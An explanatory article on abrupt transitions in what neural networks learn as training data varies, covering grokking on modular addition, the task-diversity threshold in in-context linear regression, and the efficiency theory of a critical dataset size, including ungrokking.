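# Sharp transitions in what neural networks learn as their training data varies

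## What an abrupt change along a data axis is

A data-axis transition is an abrupt change in what neural networks learn as one property of their training data varies, such as the number of examples or the number of distinct problems the examples come from. Researchers can see it by training separate networks on data that differ in that property and comparing the results. Over most of the property's range, a small change makes little difference, but near a threshold value, a small change produces a network that works differently. Networks on one side of the threshold have memorized their training data and fail on anything else, while networks on the other side also solve cases that weren't in the training data.

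An abrupt change along a data axis resembles two better-known phenomena. A network can improve suddenly during a single training run, and large models sometimes have abilities that smaller ones lack. Writers use "emergence" and "phase transition" for all three, so it is easy to apply evidence about one to another where it does not hold.

### One network learning to add

Addition modulo 113 is a small arithmetic problem that can introduce the vocabulary. Two whole numbers between 0 and 112 are added as usual, and 113 is subtracted if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Each number has 113 possible values, which makes 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs, few enough to check a network on every one.

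Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on 30 per cent of these pairs, about 3,830. Those pairs formed the *training set*, the examples used to adjust the network's weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. The other 70 per cent formed the *test set*, which was not used in training. Random guessing would get about 1 in 113 test pairs right, just under 1 per cent.

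An *optimizer step* is one update of the weights, and an *epoch* is one full pass through the training set. Every step in this experiment used the whole training set, so each step was also an epoch. More often, a step uses a batch of B examples, so S steps process S × B examples, counting repeats. Nanda and colleagues also applied *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights that, throughout training, shrinks any weight that the training examples do not keep large.

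Training accuracy soon reached 100 per cent. Test accuracy stayed low for thousands more epochs, then climbed to nearly 100 per cent after around 10,000. Researchers call it *grokking* when a network generalizes long after fitting its training data.

The network had moved from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one. A *memorizing solution* stores the training examples, in effect as a lookup table, and gives no useful answer for pairs outside the table. A *generalizing solution* also works on examples absent from training. Nanda and colleagues worked out the generalizing solution for this problem. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle, combines the two angles with the trigonometric identities for a sum, and gives the highest score to the answer whose angle matches. Both solutions fit the training set perfectly, so training accuracy can't be used to distinguish them.

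The distinction between memorizing and generalizing also applies to whole tasks when a network does *in-context learning*, which means solving a task from examples in the prompt with no change to the weights. A *task* is one underlying rule that generates many examples. Addition modulo 113 could be one task and addition modulo 97 another, and a prompt might contain several worked sums under an unnamed modulus, followed by one to complete. A memorizing solution works only for the moduli that occurred in training, while a generalizing solution also works for new ones.

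### Steps, data and size

The jump in the run just described is a *time-wise transition*, an abrupt change within one training run as steps accumulate. The run follows one network, with one random starting point and one training set, and each epoch's weights develop from those of the epoch before. An experimenter can therefore save the network before, during and after the jump and examine how it changed. Nanda and colleagues did this by measuring how well the network performed when they kept only the part of its output that came from the circular algorithm. They found that this part formed between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while test performance was still poor. Test performance improved suddenly afterwards, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorized answers.

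One can look for a *data-axis transition* by training many networks, each from its own starting point and on a different number of pairs N, and plotting final test accuracy against N. Nanda and colleagues ran a coarse version of this experiment. With 10 or 20 per cent of the pairs, their networks had not generalized by epoch 40,000. With 30 to 50 per cent, they grokked. With 60 per cent or more, there was no delay between fitting the training pairs and solving the others. The outcome at epoch 40,000 therefore switched from failure to near-perfect addition between 2,554 and 3,831 pairs.

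A *scale-wise transition* is an abrupt change between models that differ in size or training compute. In the arithmetic example, this would mean keeping the training pairs fixed and varying the number of layers or their width. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the usual definition for language models, which is that an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives a small-scale case, in which transformers trained on sums of up to 35 digits were tested on 40-digit sums. One-layer networks failed on the longer sums at every width tested, and when the group added layers at a fixed width, highly successful networks first appeared at three layers.

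Both of these comparisons are between networks trained separately, so the network that saw 30 per cent of the pairs did not develop from the one that saw 20 per cent. Each point on the plot is the end of one run, and it depends on that run's random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of the run) and on when the experimenter stopped training.

Whether a network counts as having generalized can depend on when training stops. Nanda's network with 30 per cent of the pairs would count as a failure at epoch 5,000 and as a success at epoch 40,000. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trained a network on 1,532 pairs, only 12 per cent of the full set, and it also reached full test accuracy, after about 18 million epochs. The switch between 20 and 30 per cent therefore marks how much data the network needed to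 generalize within 40,000 epochs. This differs from the critical dataset size, the number of examples at which training favours memorizing and generalizing solutions equally. If extra data only make a jump during training happen sooner, stopping every run at the same epoch will still produce an apparent threshold on the data axis.

### Properties of the data that can vary

The number of examples is the simplest property of a training set to change, but there are others, and most of them have a version in modular addition.

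| Property | What might differ between two training sets |
|---|---|
| Number of examples (N) | 2,500 training pairs, or 4,000 |
| Number of distinct tasks (M) | Sums under 8 different moduli, or under 64 |
| Recurrence of items | The same sum several times within one training sequence (burstiness), or equally often but scattered over the whole data |
| Coverage of combinations | Each first number with 20 different partners, or with 60 |
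| Number of environments | No arithmetic counterpart; the usual case is an agent that learns by trial and error in 10 game levels, or in 1,000 |
| Count or share of a special kind of example | 50 deliberately wrong sums among thousands of correct ones, or 500 |

These properties tend to change together. In modular addition, every pair is a combination of two numbers, so adding new pairs raises both N and coverage. Doubling N at a fixed number of epochs also doubles the number of examples the network processes. A plot may show one property on its horizontal axis when two or three are changing.

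### What "abrupt" means in practice

An experiment measures only a limited number of points, so it cannot show a literal break in a curve. Claims of abruptness rest on one of three signs: a curve that is steep on a logarithmic axis, a curve that steepens as another variable grows, or results that split into two groups across random seeds.

A steep rise on a logarithmic axis is the most common sign of an abrupt change, and the weakest. On such an axis, the distance from 10 to 100 is the same as from 1,000 to 10,000. Suppose a network's score on new tasks followed the formula M/(M + 1,000). It would score 9 per cent at M = 100, 50 per cent at 1,000 and 91 per cent at 10,000. On an ordinary axis, this curve rises fastest at the start and then flattens, and nothing special happens at 1,000. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 1,000,000, the same curve looks nearly flat, rises through the middle third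 of the plot and flattens again, so there appears to be a threshold at 1,000.

A similar pattern occurs in real data. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to fit linear relationships from examples in the prompt, counting each underlying relationship (a regression vector) as one task. The networks behaved like the memorizing solution up to about 64 tasks, and matched the generalizing one on new tasks by 32,768. That is only nine ticks on an axis marked in powers of two, but it is a 512-fold increase in M, and they describe the change in performance as a smooth crossover. One way to measure abruptness is the factor by which the property must grow to take the score from a tenth to nine tenths of its full change. The made-up formula above needs a factor of 81. The switch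 in Nanda's runs took a factor of at most 1.5, at that one stopping point.

The score on the vertical axis can also make a curve steeper. Accuracy counts each answer as 1 or 0, with no credit for coming close. Suppose an answer has ten digits and all of them must be right. The chance of a fully correct answer is then the tenth power of the chance of getting each digit right. As the chance per digit rises from 50 to 70, 90 and 99 per cent, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1 to 3, 35 and 90 per cent. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) adds that measuring only a few points on such a curve makes the rise look like a jump.

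Modular addition has one-symbol answers, but its accuracy can also jump. The network scores each of the 113 candidate answers, and the highest score wins. Suppose that, on a test pair, the memorized material gives 5 points to a wrong answer and the circular algorithm gives g points to the right one, and that g grows slowly with the number of training pairs. The answer is wrong at g = 4.9 and right at g = 5.1. Varma and colleagues measured something close to this. As the training set grew, the ratio between the two solutions' contributions to the correct answer's score changed steadily over six orders of magnitude, while accuracy changed sharply with that ratio. The change in answers is real, since a network at g = 5.1 does add correctly, but it is steep because only the highest-scoring answer counts.

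Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this objection to scale-wise jumps in 2023. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they found that many step-like curves became mostly smooth when they replaced pass/fail scores with continuous ones, but they allowed that some genuine discontinuities might exist. Zhao reports that, by their own count, 8 per cent of the most jump-prone datasets in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, still showed a jump.

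Later work has also found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored two multiple-choice benchmarks using the probability that the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, which averages squared errors in the predicted probabilities. Both measures still showed the same kind of tipping point as accuracy. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic among the tasks for which a change of metric does not remove the jump. Re-scoring can therefore test whether a jump depends on the metric, and claims based on accuracy alone have not yet been tested this way.

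A curve that steepens as another quantity grows is better evidence of an abrupt change. Raventós and colleagues held the number of steps at 500,000 and raised the batch size from 256 to 1,024, which gave the networks four times as many training sequences per task. The extra sequences moved the networks' predictions towards the memorizing solution when there were fewer than about 16,000 tasks, and towards the generalizing one when there were more than about 33,000. The curves for different amounts of data therefore crossed, and the change around the crossing was steeper with more data. Raventós and colleagues call this crossing the task-diversity threshold. A logarithmic axis stretches every curve in the same way, so it cannot create a crossing. However, the perfectly sharp transition is an extrapolation to unlimited sequences per task.

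The remaining sign, a split of the trained networks into two groups, shows up only with many seeds per setting. Zhao and colleagues took a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scrambled its last attention layer and its output layer, and continued its training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test. They trained 80 networks on each mixture. When MMLU made up 5 per cent of the data, most networks scored near zero because they failed to produce a valid option. At 10 per cent, one group still scored near zero and the other scored at or above 25 per cent, the level of random guessing. Above 20 per cent, all the networks scored around 25 per cent or higher. The split persisted under a continuous measure of error. An experimenter who ran one seed per mixture would see a clean jump, and its position would depend on the seed.

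In their addition experiments, with 200 seeds for each model size, the most common result jumped at a certain size, while the average result and the share of successful networks mostly rose gradually. The jump reflected the large gap in results between successful and unsuccessful networks, whose proportions changed gradually.

Networks trained on modular addition do not always fall into two clear groups. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, ten seeds at each of 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six finished with intermediate test accuracy, one of them at 83 per cent, and many others stayed on a plateau for millions of epochs before they solved every pair. Some networks that look like a third group may only be partway through a slow transition over training time.

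## Varying the number of distinct tasks

Linear regression is convenient for varying the number of distinct tasks, M, because an experimenter can generate as many tasks as needed and calculate how a perfect memorizer and a perfect generalizer would each answer any prompt. Raventós and colleagues relied on this in their sweep over M, and later groups have copied the design, extended it and disputed part of its interpretation.

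### The design of the sweep

Each task in this experiment is a regression vector w of eight numbers (d = 8). To make an example, a program draws an input x, also eight numbers, and computes the target y = w·x + noise, where w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. The noise is random with variance 0.25, so it typically shifts y by about 0.5, while the targets have a spread of nearly 3. A prompt holds 16 pairs of x and y, all made with the same w. The network predicts each y from its x and the pairs before it, so it has no examples for the first prediction and 15 for the last. Training minimizes the squared error averaged over all 16 predictions.

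Before each run, Raventós and colleagues drew M regression vectors from a standard normal distribution and kept that list fixed. Each training sequence combined one vector, chosen at random from the list, with newly drawn inputs and noise. Because only the vectors recurred, a network could gain nothing by memorizing sequences, but it could memorize the list of vectors.

The network was a transformer with 8 layers, 128-dimensional embeddings and 2 attention heads. For each setting, the group tried up to three learning rates (how far each step moves the weights) and kept the largest at which training was stable. A run took about four hours on a TPU v2-8, one of Google's machines for training networks. The group held S at 500,000 steps and B at 256 for every M, so each network processed 500,000 × 256 = 128 million sequences.

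Because the total number of training sequences was fixed, increasing the number of tasks, M, reduced the number of sequences for each one. With M = 2¹⁴ = 16,384 tasks, each vector appeared in about 128,000,000 / 16,384 ≈ 7,800 sequences. With M = 2²⁰, a little over a million tasks, each appeared in about 122, so the network had 64 times as many vectors to memorize and saw each one 1/64 as often.

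### Two predictors known in advance

The memorizing predictor in this setting has the list of M training vectors built in. It checks how well each one fits the examples in the prompt and averages the list, giving more weight to vectors that fit better. For training vector wᵢ, the misfit on the earlier pairs in the prompt is

Eᵢ = Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)²

and the estimate of the hidden vector is

ŵ = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σᵢ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

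where σ² is the noise variance. The prediction for a new input x is then ŵ·x. This is Bayes' rule with a prior that gives each training vector probability 1/M and every other vector probability zero. No predictor can have a lower expected training loss. Raventós and colleagues call it the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE.

The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, which has no list and works only from the examples in the prompt:

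ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X holds the earlier inputs as rows, y holds their targets and I is the identity matrix. Without the σ²I term this would be ordinary least squares. The term pulls the estimate towards zero by the right amount for hidden vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution, so no predictor does better on average on new tasks from that distribution.

In a made-up case with d = 1, the training list contains only the slopes 2 and −1, and a prompt comes from a new task with slope 1. After one example, x = 1 and y = 1, the memorizing predictor estimates a slope of 1.99 and ridge regression estimates 0.8. After ten such examples, ridge regression estimates 0.98, while the memorizing predictor estimates 2, the nearest slope in its list. The memorizing predictor does better on a training task. Given one example from the slope-2 task (x = 1, y = 2), it estimates 2 and ridge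 regression estimates 1.6.

To see which predictor a trained network resembled, Raventós and colleagues measured the distance between their outputs:

Δ = average over prompts of (1/Kd) Σₖ (fₖ − ŷₖ)²

K is the number of pairs in a prompt, fₖ is the network's kth prediction, and ŷₖ is the reference predictor's. A distance of zero means the network and the reference predictor give identical answers. They calculated the distance from the network to each predictor on prompts from both the training tasks and new tasks.

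The memorizing predictor also improves on new tasks as M grows, because a longer list of training vectors is more likely to include one near the new vector. Falling error on new tasks was therefore not enough to show that the network wasn't memorizing. The group ruled out memorization by comparing the network with both predictors. As M rose, the network's error on new tasks fell much faster than the memorizing predictor's and approached that of ridge regression. On the training tasks, its error rose above the memorizing predictor's, so the network had learned a solution with a higher training loss than memorizing would have given.

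A network's outputs may match those of ridge regression without the network carrying out ridge regression internally. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied small transformers trained on several kinds of task, including Markov chains, which are sequences where each symbol's probabilities depend on the symbol before. Three common chains made up 90 per cent of the training sequences, and many rare ones shared the rest. Yan and colleagues identified the two solutions with the same kind of output comparison, then removed directions from the networks' internal activations. Removing the directions that encoded the common chains raised the loss on those chains by 132 per cent of the improvement the network had gained from context, but raised the loss on unseen chains by only 13 per cent of that improvement. Removing a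 second, nearly perpendicular set raised the loss by 2 per cent of the improvement on the common chains and almost 100 per cent on unseen chains. In these networks the two solutions were separate computations, and one network could hold both.

### Where the curves cross

Performance changes smoothly as the number of distinct tasks, M, rises, so Raventós and colleagues placed the threshold where the curves for different amounts of data cross. They varied the amount of data by using batch sizes of 256, 512 and 1,024 for a fixed number of steps. Using the midpoint as the threshold would be arbitrary, and the midpoint can move with the length of training.

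With 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ tasks, training on more sequences per task made the networks memorize more. With 2¹⁵ or more tasks, it moved them closer to ridge regression, on both training tasks and new tasks, so the curves of distance to ridge regression cross between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks. The second result is unexpected, because the memorizing predictor has the lowest training loss and more sequences per task should make the list of tasks easier to learn.

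Physicists locate phase transitions in simulations in a similar way. They plot a suitable quantity against temperature for systems of several sizes, and the curves cross at the transition temperature, even though each curve is smooth. In the regression experiment, the number of sequences per task takes the place of system size.

The crossing implies a sharp transition only in the limit of unlimited sequences per task. With a finite number, networks near the threshold are only part of the way to the memorizing predictor on the lower side and to ridge regression on the upper side, so the change between them is gradual. More sequences per task push the two sides apart without moving the crossing, which makes the curve steeper. As a made-up example, suppose the score is rⁿ/(rⁿ + 1), where r is M divided by the threshold and n grows with the number of sequences per task. Every curve passes through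 50 per cent at r = 1. To take the score from 10 to 90 per cent, M must grow 81-fold when n = 1, 9-fold when n = 2 and 3-fold when n = 4, and the curve becomes a step only in the limit of infinite n.

### Checks on the crossing

Larger batches also make weight updates less noisy, which might have changed the result independently of the amount of data. Raventós and colleagues therefore doubled the steps to 1 million at a batch size of 256. The networks' distances from both predictors changed almost exactly as they had when the batch size doubled, and the curves crossed at the same number of tasks. The group also trained networks with batch sizes of 128, 256 and 512 for 1 million, 500,000 and 250,000 steps, so that each processed 128 million sequences. All three behaved identically at every M, so within this range the result depended on the number of sequences. Since doubling the batch was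 much faster than doubling the steps, they used the crossing between batch sizes 256 and 512 to locate the threshold from then on.

A second concern was that networks above the threshold might have memorized if they had been trained longer. To test this, the group used a smaller transformer with 4 layers and 64-dimensional embeddings, whose threshold was lower, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. They trained it for 2 million steps at a batch size of 512, which is about 1 billion sequences and eight times the original amount. The threshold did not move. At 2¹² tasks, the network was still approaching ridge regression even though each regression vector had appeared in about 250,000 sequences.

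In the same long runs, the distance between a network below the threshold and ridge regression fell early in training, then rose again as the network moved towards the memorizing predictor, a pattern called transience. Raventós and colleagues recorded the step t* at which the distance was smallest. Up to 2¹⁰ tasks, t* grew roughly as M to the power 0.47, so quadrupling the number of tasks nearly doubled the time to the minimum. Above 2¹⁰ tasks, the distance kept falling until training ended at 2 million steps, past the point where the power law predicts a minimum. The learning curves above the threshold closely resembled those of a network that received a new regression vector for every sequence.

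The break in this scaling is suggestive, but the learning-rate schedule weakens it as evidence. The learning rate fell steadily to zero by the last step, so a network that was going to turn late in the run had little chance to do so. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from a finite number of steps with a decaying learning rate.

The group ran two further tests to find out what kind of solution the networks had learned above the threshold. In one, they built tasks that lay between pairs of training tasks by mixing two training vectors in varying proportions. They rescaled each mixture to the average length of the pair, because a plain average of two vectors that point in different directions can be very short. A half-and-half mixture is far from both originals, and the memorizing predictor failed on it at every M they tried. With 32 training tasks, the network did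 as badly on the mixtures as the memorizing predictor. With 1,024, it beat the memorizing predictor at the midpoint but fell short of ridge regression. With 32,768, it matched ridge regression at every mixing proportion.

The other test checked whether the network was memorizing imprecisely. A network that stored a blurred version of each vector would do better on new tasks than a predictor that stored the exact vectors, without having learned to do regression. Raventós and colleagues replaced each point in the memorizing predictor's prior with a small Gaussian distribution and chose the width that gave the best results on new tasks. With 2¹³ or more training tasks, the transformer still beat this smoothed predictor, even though they had tuned the width on the same tasks used for the comparison.

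They also compared the weights of the small networks. Averaging the weights of two networks that have found essentially the same solution often gives a network that works about as well as either. The group trained four networks at each M and four more with unlimited tasks, all from the same starting weights. Averaging a limited-task network with an unlimited-task one raised the training loss only slightly when M was about 2¹³ or more, but considerably below that. This is further evidence that the kind of solution changes, though the signs of the change appear at different values of M. For the small network, the scaling of t* breaks just above 2¹⁰ tasks, the crossing comes between 2¹¹ and 2¹², and the effect of averaging changes around 2¹³. These values span a factor of about eight, which roughly indicates how precisely the threshold can be known in a network this size.

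### Does the drift towards memorization ever stop?

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, repeated the regression experiment and two others, one about drawing balls from urns and one about classifying items. In all three, networks went from memorizing to generalizing as M increased. But they reject the claim that more training only brings a network closer to ridge regression when M is above the threshold.

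Their objection concerns the measure. A partly trained network makes errors that put it far from both reference predictors. Further training removes those errors, so the network can approach ridge regression and the memorizing predictor at the same time. Wurgaft and colleagues used a relative distance, which takes the difference between a network's two distances, divides it by the distance between the two predictors and rescales the result so that 0 means ridge regression and 1 means the memorizing predictor. In networks trained on 256 and 512 regression tasks for 100,000 steps, the distance to both predictors fell, but it fell faster for the memorizing one, so the relative distance kept rising. They think these networks would probably start moving away from ridge regression eventually, though perhaps only after very long training.

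The objection to the measure is sound, so a falling distance to ridge regression cannot by itself show that memorization has stopped. But it does not overturn the original threshold. Wurgaft's regression tasks had a noise variance of about 0.03, against 0.25 in the original, and 512 tasks is far below the 16,384 or more at which the original base network crossed over. Wurgaft and colleagues also accept that the time needed to return to memorization could become infinite once there are enough tasks for the two predictors to give nearly the same answers. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) offers some support for a finite limit in networks trained on Markov chains. Above roughly 256 chains, a network memorized only some of them, and a straight-line extrapolation suggests that it would memorize none beyond about 5,000. A separate estimate, based on how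 long memorization took, gave a consistent figure. Both are extrapolations, so it remains open whether the threshold is permanent or moves very slowly with training.

### What moves the threshold

The threshold rises with the dimension of the task. Raventós and colleagues repeated the sweep at d = 8, 16 and 32, with twice as many examples in the prompt as dimensions, and raised the noise with d to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant. They used a larger transformer, with 12 layers and 256-dimensional embeddings, because the task at d = 32 needs more capacity. The thresholds were about 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks, so doubling the dimension roughly doubled the threshold. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, a 2025 analysis of simplified transformers, finds similar scaling, with the transition at a fixed ratio of tasks to dimension.

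This growth is slow compared with the growth in the number of possible tasks. A grid over the space of regression vectors with only four values per component would have 4⁸ = 65,536 vectors at d = 8, but more than 4 billion at d = 16 and about 2 × 10¹⁹ at d = 32. A predictor that relied on having a training vector near every new one would need roughly that many. With 2²⁰ tasks, the memorizing predictor fell further behind ridge regression as d increased, while the transformer stayed close to ridge regression at all the dimensions tested. The linear relationship is less certain, because it rests on three thresholds, each located only to within a factor of about two. Anything from a twofold to an eightfold rise between d = 8 and d = 32 would fit.

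Weight decay lowers the threshold number of tasks above which networks generalize. When Raventós and colleagues increased weight decay over three orders of magnitude, the threshold fell with each increase. However, networks with more weight decay matched ridge regression less closely above the threshold, so they generalized less well.

The threshold rises with network size, then levels off. In the small transformer, more layers or wider embeddings both raised the crossing, but wider embeddings made no difference in the base network. The group attributes this to the base network already having enough capacity. Yan and colleagues found a similar flattening on Markov chains at 30,000 training steps. Networks of width 32, 128, 256 and 512 switched to the generalizing solution at about 32, 150, 315 and 390 rare chains, respectively. They define the threshold as the number of rare chains at which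 a network's outputs are equally close to both predictors. Because this is a midpoint rather than a crossing, it also shifts with longer training and is not interchangeable with a threshold defined by a crossing.

Yan and colleagues also separated the number of tasks from the amount of data per task. In their standard sweep, as in the original regression experiment, adding tasks left less data for each. When they instead kept each rare chain's share of the training data constant, a network of width 128 kept memorizing as the number of chains rose to 256, whereas in the standard sweep it had already switched by then. They conclude that the shrinking data per task drives the transition, rather than the number of tasks.

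The sweep does not fully support that conclusion. The rare chains' combined share of the data grows with their number and would have had to exceed 100 per cent at 1,024 chains. The nearest feasible run gave each chain half the intended data, and the network generalized. Within the range tested, the preference for memorizing was much weaker at 256 chains than at 64. The regression results also conflict with a simple version of the claim, since above the crossing, raising the data per task at a fixed M moved networks towards ridge regression. The two findings may be compatible if the amount of data per task matters most when there are few enough tasks to memorize. Neither experiment covers both regimes in one setting.

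### What counts as a distinct task

The number of regression vectors doesn't measure how different they are. In the original sweep, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so the experiment shows generalization to unseen tasks from that distribution. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) also varied how spread out the tasks were. They used regression vectors of length 1 in ten dimensions, which all lie on the surface of a sphere, and drew training tasks only from a cap around one point. They set the diversity with the cap's half-angle, which ranged from 15 degrees to 180 degrees (the whole sphere).

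Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120 degrees did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Above about 120 degrees, they did equally well everywhere, including on tasks pointing directly away from the cap's centre. Label noise with variance 0.25 raised this threshold to about 135 degrees. In ten dimensions, a cap of 120 degrees covers about 94 per cent of the sphere's surface, so the training data for networks that solved the whole space left out only a small part of it.

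Goddard and colleagues then varied the cap and the number of tasks together, training 480 networks on 4 to 2,048 tasks. Some networks solved only the training tasks, some solved new tasks inside the cap, and some solved tasks anywhere on the sphere. The boundaries between these three regimes run diagonally across the plot of angle against number of tasks, so a threshold in M measured at one spread of tasks does not apply at another.

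Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large text corpus into tasks or measure their diversity, and how far the tasks that language models solve from examples differ from those in their training text. Their sweep suggests that more text of the same kind would not be enough, since below the threshold number of tasks, extra data without extra tasks made performance on new tasks worse. Testing this on a language model would first require a definition of a task that allows M to be varied on purpose, and a substitute for the two reference predictors, which no one can write down for natural language.

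## Varying the size of the training set in grokking

In the regression sweep, every training sequence held new inputs, so a network could memorize the tasks but not the examples. Grokking experiments instead train the network on the same N examples thousands of times, so it can memorize every answer. N affects both whether the network ends up memorizing or generalizing and how long that takes.

### Less data, longer training

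Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported and named the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers to fill in operation tables, which list the answer for every pair of inputs. They represented each input as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn from the examples how the symbols were related. When they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97, training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy took nearly a million steps to reach that level.

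To measure how N changes this delay, the group used a table with 14,400 entries. Each entry gives the result of applying one rearrangement of five objects and then another, with 120 possible rearrangements for each step. They trained seven networks at each size and recorded when test accuracy first reached 99 per cent. When they trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table, each percentage point they removed increased the median time by 40 to 50 per cent, so removing five points would multiply it by five to eight. The time needed to fit the training examples hardly changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

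Because of this steep rise, a threshold that exists only because training was stopped can look permanent. At the rate Power and colleagues measured, doubling the number of steps would let a network generalize with only about two percentage points less data. They also found that weight decay more than halved the data a network needed, compared with most other changes to training, but they trained for at most 100,000 steps. Neither result shows whether there is a training set size below which a network would only memorize, however long it trained.

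### Efficiency and the critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues argue that there is such a size. Their argument starts from the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = cross-entropy + (α/2)‖θ‖²

Cross-entropy measures how little probability the network assigns to the right answers, ‖θ‖ is the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), and α is the strength of weight decay. A network that already gets every training example right can still lower its cross-entropy by scaling up its logits (the scores it gives to the possible answers), which makes it more confident. Larger logits need larger weights, which weight decay penalizes, so training settles where the two effects balance.

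Suppose a network contains two circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes, where a circuit is an internal mechanism that turns an input into logits. Varma and colleagues define a circuit's *efficiency* as the size of the logits it produces per unit of weight norm. A more efficient circuit lowers the cross-entropy further for the same weight-norm penalty, so training strengthens it and weakens the other. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient but takes longer to develop, the network memorizes first and generalizes later, which is grokking.

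The group checked this reasoning in a simulation with two lookup tables, one correct on every input and one correct only on training inputs. Gradient descent could adjust the strength of each table. When the generalizing table was more efficient and slower to learn, test loss fell after a delay. When both tables were equally fast to learn, there was no delay, and when the generalizing table was less efficient, test loss never fell.

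If the network already answers a new training example correctly, it doesn't need to change, and its efficiency stays the same. If it gets the example wrong, it needs extra weight norm to store the answer, so its efficiency falls. A generalizing circuit gets nearly every new example right and a memorizing circuit gets nearly every one wrong, so memorizing becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while generalizing does not. Memorizing should be more efficient when there are only a few examples. At some larger size the two are equally efficient, and Varma and colleagues call this the critical dataset size.

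As a made-up example, suppose that to produce logits of a certain size, the generalizing circuit needs a squared weight norm of 1,600 at any training set size N, and the memorizing circuit needs a squared weight norm of N. The memorizing circuit then needs a quarter as much as the generalizing circuit at N = 400 and four times as much at N = 6,400. They need the same amount at N = 1,600, which is the critical dataset size. Doubling the weight decay α doubles both penalties, so the critical size doesn't change. The theory therefore predicts that the critical size doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some. This requires the two squared norms to grow in proportion as the logits grow, as they do in the simulation. Otherwise the critical size would depend on the size of the logits, which α influences.

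In the regression sweep, by contrast, stronger weight decay lowered the task-diversity threshold, probably because the memorizing predictor there had a lower training loss than ridge regression. The weight decay strength α therefore determined how much extra loss a smaller weight norm could offset. In grokking experiments, both solutions fit the training set, and the difference in weight norm determines which one the network learns.

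### Testing the theory on modular addition

Varma and colleagues tested these predictions on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113. To measure how efficient memorizing is on its own, they trained networks on random answers, which have no pattern to learn. To measure generalizing on its own, they trained networks on large sets and kept those in which the circular algorithm accounted for more than 95 per cent of the size of the logits. They varied the training set size N, the random seed and the strength of weight decay. The weight norm needed to produce a given logit rose with N in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in the generalizing ones.

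The averages fit the theory, but individual networks varied widely, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones. Using random answers may also overstate how hard real sums are to memorize, because a network can store 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as one fact but has to store them separately when their answers are random.

The theory also predicts that a network that has learned to generalize will go back to memorizing if training continues on a set smaller than the critical size, because the memorizing circuit is more efficient there. This differs from the usual cases of forgetting, where a network loses an old task while learning a new one, because the smaller set contains no new examples and nothing that contradicts the general rule.

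Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until test accuracy was 100 per cent, then continued training on a random subset. As the subset size decreased, final test accuracy dropped sharply from high to near zero, even though training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this loss of test accuracy *ungrokking*. The curves of test accuracy against subset size were almost the same for different strengths of weight decay, as predicted. They repeated the experiment on nine other arithmetic and permutation problems, and in most of them the position of the drop did not depend on weight decay either.

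Ungrokking is the strongest evidence for the efficiency theory. If small training sets only made the generalizing solution hard to find, a network that had already found it should not lose it. The result is also compatible with Power's finding that weight decay more than halves the data needed. Stronger weight decay can speed up the switch to generalizing, and so lower the threshold within a fixed number of steps, without changing the critical size.

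Near the critical size, the theory allows training either to strengthen one circuit until it dominates or to leave a mixture that solves only some of the test pairs. Varma and colleagues call the second outcome *semi-grokking*, and they searched for it with the 200 training runs described earlier. They chose training set sizes slightly above their estimate of the critical size, hoping that chance would give a few networks an unusually inefficient generalizing circuit.

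The few networks that ended with intermediate accuracy support the theory less strongly than ungrokking does. The theory did not strictly require mixtures, and the group suspects that many of these networks would have solved every pair with more training. The group suggests that a network may develop several generalizing circuits in turn, each more efficient but slower to learn than the last, which would produce plateaus on the way to full accuracy.

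### Why the measured threshold depends on the procedure

The amount of data a network needs to generalize can depend on how it was trained. Varma and colleagues trained one network from scratch on about 2,000 pairs, or 16 per cent of the table, and it ended at roughly 70 per cent test accuracy. Networks that had already solved the whole table and then trained on a subset ended at the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, or 6 to 8 per cent. This difference should not occur if the critical size depends only on the fixed efficiencies of the memorizing and generalizing circuits. The group concludes that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds, and different circuits have different efficiencies.

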